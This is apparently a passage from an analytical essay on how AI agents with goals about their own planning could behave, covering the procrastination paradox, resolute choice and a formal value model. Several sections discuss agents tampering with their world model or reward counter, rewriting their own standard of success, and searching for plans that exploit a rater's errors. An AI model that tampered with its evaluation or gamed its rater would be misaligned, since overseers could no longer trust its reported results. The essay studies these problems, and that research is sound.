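Another reader found the paradox hard to take seriously, since many methods of reasoning fail in infinite situations, and such situations seem unlikely. The reply, which a commenter traces to Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection*, is that a person sees at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it. A formal theory that doesn't yield this conclusion hasn't captured how people reason about such cases, so we have less reason to trust it elsewhere.

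That is a fair reason to study the paradox, but it may not be a problem for an agent that works with probabilities. Under the second condition, an agent must press the button if it believes there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance that none of its successors will press it. If pressing had a downside, the agent would also have to weigh that against the risk.

### Changing what counts as good planning

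An agent that wants to plan well could also change what "planning well" means. The blogger lsusr raises a broader version of this problem in *self reference breaks the orthogonality thesis*. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* argues for a narrower version, and lsusr quotes its exception for goals that "refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence". lsusr thinks the exception should cover goals that refer to any part of the agent's thinking machinery. A powerful agent that wants to change the physical world has to include itself in its model of that world, because it is part of it.

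lsusr divides such an agent into a world model, which the agent keeps updating to match the world, and a search function, which looks for ways to make the world match the goal. The search could score well by physically altering the model so that it reports success. lsusr concludes that the goal has to include "don't break the world model", and that powerful agents therefore can't have just any goal. lsusr also thinks that a clever enough model could manipulate the search into making its own predictions come true.

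Several readers disagreed. One objected to treating the parts of a single agent as if they were agents in conflict. Another pointed out that an agent that wants something difficult already has a reason to keep its model accurate, since it needs the model to get what it wants.

A third argued that the agent would judge the change by its present model. Suppose an agent can make 100 paperclips, or make none and set its paperclip counter to a million. If its goal is to make paperclips, its present model predicts 100 from the first plan and 0 from the second, so it leaves the counter alone. If its goal is a high reading on the counter, it will set the counter to a million, which achieves the goal it has.

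Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, defend current-RF (current reward function) optimization, a design principle based on this idea. These objections seem to succeed for goals about outcomes. lsusr has shown that designers must state such goals carefully, but has not shown that powerful agents can't have them.

Goals about planning are harder to protect. Suppose an agent wants its plans to meet its own standard of good planning, and 60 per cent of them do. A month of study would raise the figure to 80 per cent, but the agent could also rewrite its standard so that every plan passes. If "its own standard" means the one it has now, the rewrite leaves the figure at 60 per cent. If it means whichever standard the agent has at the time, the rewrite raises the figure to 100 per cent. In the second case, judging the rewrite by the agent's present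 goal doesn't rule it out, because that goal refers to the later standard.

A designer could require the agent to always judge its planning by its original standard. If good planning is the agent's whole goal, it would then have no reason to correct that standard if it were wrong, for example because it ignored the time and computation that thinking takes, since the goal includes nothing else to check the standard against. An agent with a goal about outcomes can correct its standard by looking at the results of its plans.

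One reader suggested that the agent could instead build a separate optimiser to do the planning, since the new optimiser's goal needn't refer to its own machinery. lsusr replied that the circle would remain if the optimiser served the original agent's wishes and those wishes were also about the optimiser. Delegation also wouldn't satisfy an agent that values doing the planning itself, just as a crossword lover gets nothing from building a machine that solves the puzzle for her.

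The earlier theorems about self-endorsement assume that only outward behaviour affects utility, so they don't settle whether such an agent would keep its present design. Suppose an agent reads its actions from a table and gets 10 units of utility from the results. It would get 2 more for working out the same actions by deliberation. Replacing the table with a deliberating program would raise the agent's utility from 10 to 12 without changing its behaviour, so the agent strictly prefers to modify itself.

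### Plans that fool the rater

Even if the agent can't change the standard, it still needs something to rate its plans, such as a formula, a model of a person's judgement or a part of its own program. The AI researcher Alex Turner argues that an agent whose goal is to find highly rated plans will look for plans that exploit the rater's mistakes.

Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard and behave well. One child cares about doing so, while the other cares about having plans that his mother would rate as hard work and good behaviour, and uses a model of her to predict the ratings. They act alike at first. Then the second child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and that plans to spend time near the teacher get slightly higher ratings. If he becomes far more intelligent, he might discover that writing certain strange symbols on a blackboard and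 tilting his head makes his model of her return 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9.

A wide search makes this problem worse even if the rater has no strange weaknesses. Suppose all the available plans are equally good, and the rating of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the rating of the best-looking plan will be about 8 points too high if the agent compares three plans, 32 if it compares 1,000, and 49 if it compares a million. This is called the optimizer's curse. The agent could correct for it by distrusting very high ratings, but it would need to know how large the errors usually are, and a wide enough search would also find plans for which the correction was wrong.

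Judging futures by the present reward function doesn't solve this problem. The second child finds inputs for which his model of his mother gives absurd answers, without tampering with her or the model.

Turner doesn't object to rating plans. Someone who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using ratings to have fun. He would have the second child's problem only if his goal were to find the plan he would rate as most fun. A reflective agent that wants to work hard has a reason to avoid thoughts that trick it into misjudging what hard work is, whereas an agent that wants high ratings has a reason to look for such thoughts. Turner is about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train a rater that is secure against a planner as intelligent as itself, and about 90 per cent confident even if the rater is reasonably smarter than the planner.

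His main critic replied that giving an agent the right goal directly is also error-prone. If people reward an agent for making diamonds but sometimes mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones, the agent may come to want the pictures. Even an agent that wants diamonds has to decide what counts as one. For example, it might find a way to save energy that leaves some impurities in the stones. If it keeps looking for such savings, it will keep testing the limits of its concept of a diamond, much as the second child tests his model of his mother.

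The critic also thought that an imperfect rater could be good enough, especially if it saw all the reasoning behind a plan. An agent that wants only to believe it has diamonds may be pursuing exactly what it wants, so it isn't necessarily confused.

If an agent that wants diamonds learned that a plan's high rating was a mistake, it would drop the plan, but an agent whose goal is to "have highly rated plans" would keep it. This supports Turner's distinction. But the critic is right that an agent has to notice a mistake before it can drop the plan. Turner accepts that the first child could make a terrible mistake, such as letting a friend operate on his brain to make him more hardworking, but claims that the child wouldn't go looking for such mistakes.

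How the agent produces its plans also matters. A defender of Turner's view compared this to choosing pictures of faces with an unreliable face detector. If the pictures come from a program that has learned to draw realistic faces, even the five highest-scoring out of 10,000 will probably be faces. Searching all possible images for the highest score would turn up patterns that fool the detector. An agent that considers only plans like those that worked before is safer in the same way, but also less likely to find an unusually good plan.

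### Keeping to a plan

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen defended one way of caring about plans, which he called resolute choice. He argued that it can be rational for an agent to carry out a plan because it adopted that plan, even if it would choose differently when considering only the options that remain.

Many people would choose $3,000 for certain over an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but would choose a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 over a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. Suppose a woman with these preferences plays a game in which she has a 25 per cent chance of getting past the first round. If she does, she can choose between the certain $3,000 and the 80 per cent chance of $4,000. Before the game, she prefers the plan to gamble, because it gives her a 0.25 × 0.8 = 20 per cent chance of $4,000, while the plan to take the certain money gives her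 a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. But if she gets past the first round, she will prefer the certain $3,000.

If she ignores this conflict, she will plan to gamble and then change her mind. If she foresees it, she might pay $5 beforehand to have someone remove the $3,000 option. A resolute chooser plans to gamble and then does so, so she gets the prospect she preferred at the start without paying the $5. McClennen took this as a practical argument for resolute choice, because the resolute chooser does better by her own preferences.

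The economist Peter Hammond drew a different conclusion in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988). He held that an agent's choice should depend only on the consequences still open to it. After surviving, the woman has the same two options as if somebody had simply offered them to her, so she should choose the same way. Hammond showed that agents who follow this principle consistently in every decision tree must satisfy the independence axiom of expected utility theory. By that axiom, if she prefers one prospect to another, she must also prefer a 25 per cent chance of the first to a 25 per cent chance of the second. Her preferences break this rule, so Hammond would trace the conflict to them and see no need for resolve.

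Hammond's conclusion depends on what counts as a consequence. If the woman dislikes abandoning plans, "$3,000 after abandoning a plan" may be worse for her than "$3,000", and the options after surviving are no longer the same as those in the simple offer. Hammond allows consequences to include anything that matters to the agent. But if we can always redescribe the consequences to fit what someone chose, the principle no longer rules out any choice.

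McClennen explains convincingly how an agent could benefit from keeping to its plans. His argument gives less support to valuing plans for their own sake, because the woman still judges her plan by the prospects it offered at the start. In this respect she resembles a UDT agent that pays $10 after the coin lands heads. A critic can also ask why, once she has survived, she should care about a preference she no longer has.

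A resolute agent that plans to gamble can reconsider if it learns that whoever promised the $4,000 is bankrupt, because its plan assumed that the prize was real. A self-modifying agent might not need resolve, because it could rewrite itself so that it had to gamble, but it would then have to gamble even after learning that it would win nothing.

### What a workable model would need

A formal model of goals about plans would need to include the agent's code and calculations in the world it describes. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, provide a starting point. The environment computes their agent, can modify it, and limits its time and space. Let *x* be a complete state of such a world, including the agent's program. We could then define the value of a state as

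*V*(*x*) = *r*(*x*) + *w* × *q*(*x*) + γ*V*(*x*′)

where *r* rates what happens in the outside world, *q* rates the agent's planning, *w* is the weight on planning, γ is a discount factor below 1, and *x*′ is the next state. To keep the formula simple, it leaves out chance. If *r* and *q* stay within fixed limits, the right-hand side is a contraction, so the definition has exactly one solution and the circularity disappears.

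The agent could still plan forever. Suppose γ is 0.9, each round of good planning has *q* = 1, and finishing the task gives a one-time reward of 5 and ends everything. Planning forever is worth *w*/(1 − 0.9), or 10*w*. If *w* is 1, that is 10, so the agent never finishes. If *w* is 0.4, it is 4, so the agent finishes at once. The designer would have to take γ into account when choosing *w*, because endless planning is worth more when γ is closer to 1. At γ = 0.99, even a weight of 0.1 would make it worth 10.

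The rating *q* would also have to remain reliable as the agent searches for plans. Basing it on facts instead of somebody's verdict might help, for example by checking the agent's forecasts against what happened. But an agent that wants accurate forecasts could make only easy ones, such as that the sun will rise. The rating would therefore need to cover which questions the agent asks, and a designer would probably also have to limit how widely the agent searches.

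If the agent may revise *q*, the model could use today's standard to judge the one proposed for tomorrow, so that no standard is ever used to judge itself. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) similarly suggests that, in organisms, the passage of time turns self-referential loops into "developmental spirals". It recommends domain theory and co-algebra for modelling them. Roughly, domain theory usually gives a circular definition its smallest solution, while co-algebra describes processes that needn't end and often uses the largest solution. For plans *a* and *b*, the choice between these tools would determine whether an endless loop counts as good planning. With either tool, a long series of small revisions could still lead to a standard that the original agent would have rejected.

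A proof that such an agent endorses itself would also need a new fairness assumption. This assumption would have to allow utility to depend on how well the agent plans, but still exclude environments that punish agents for irrelevant features such as their programming language.
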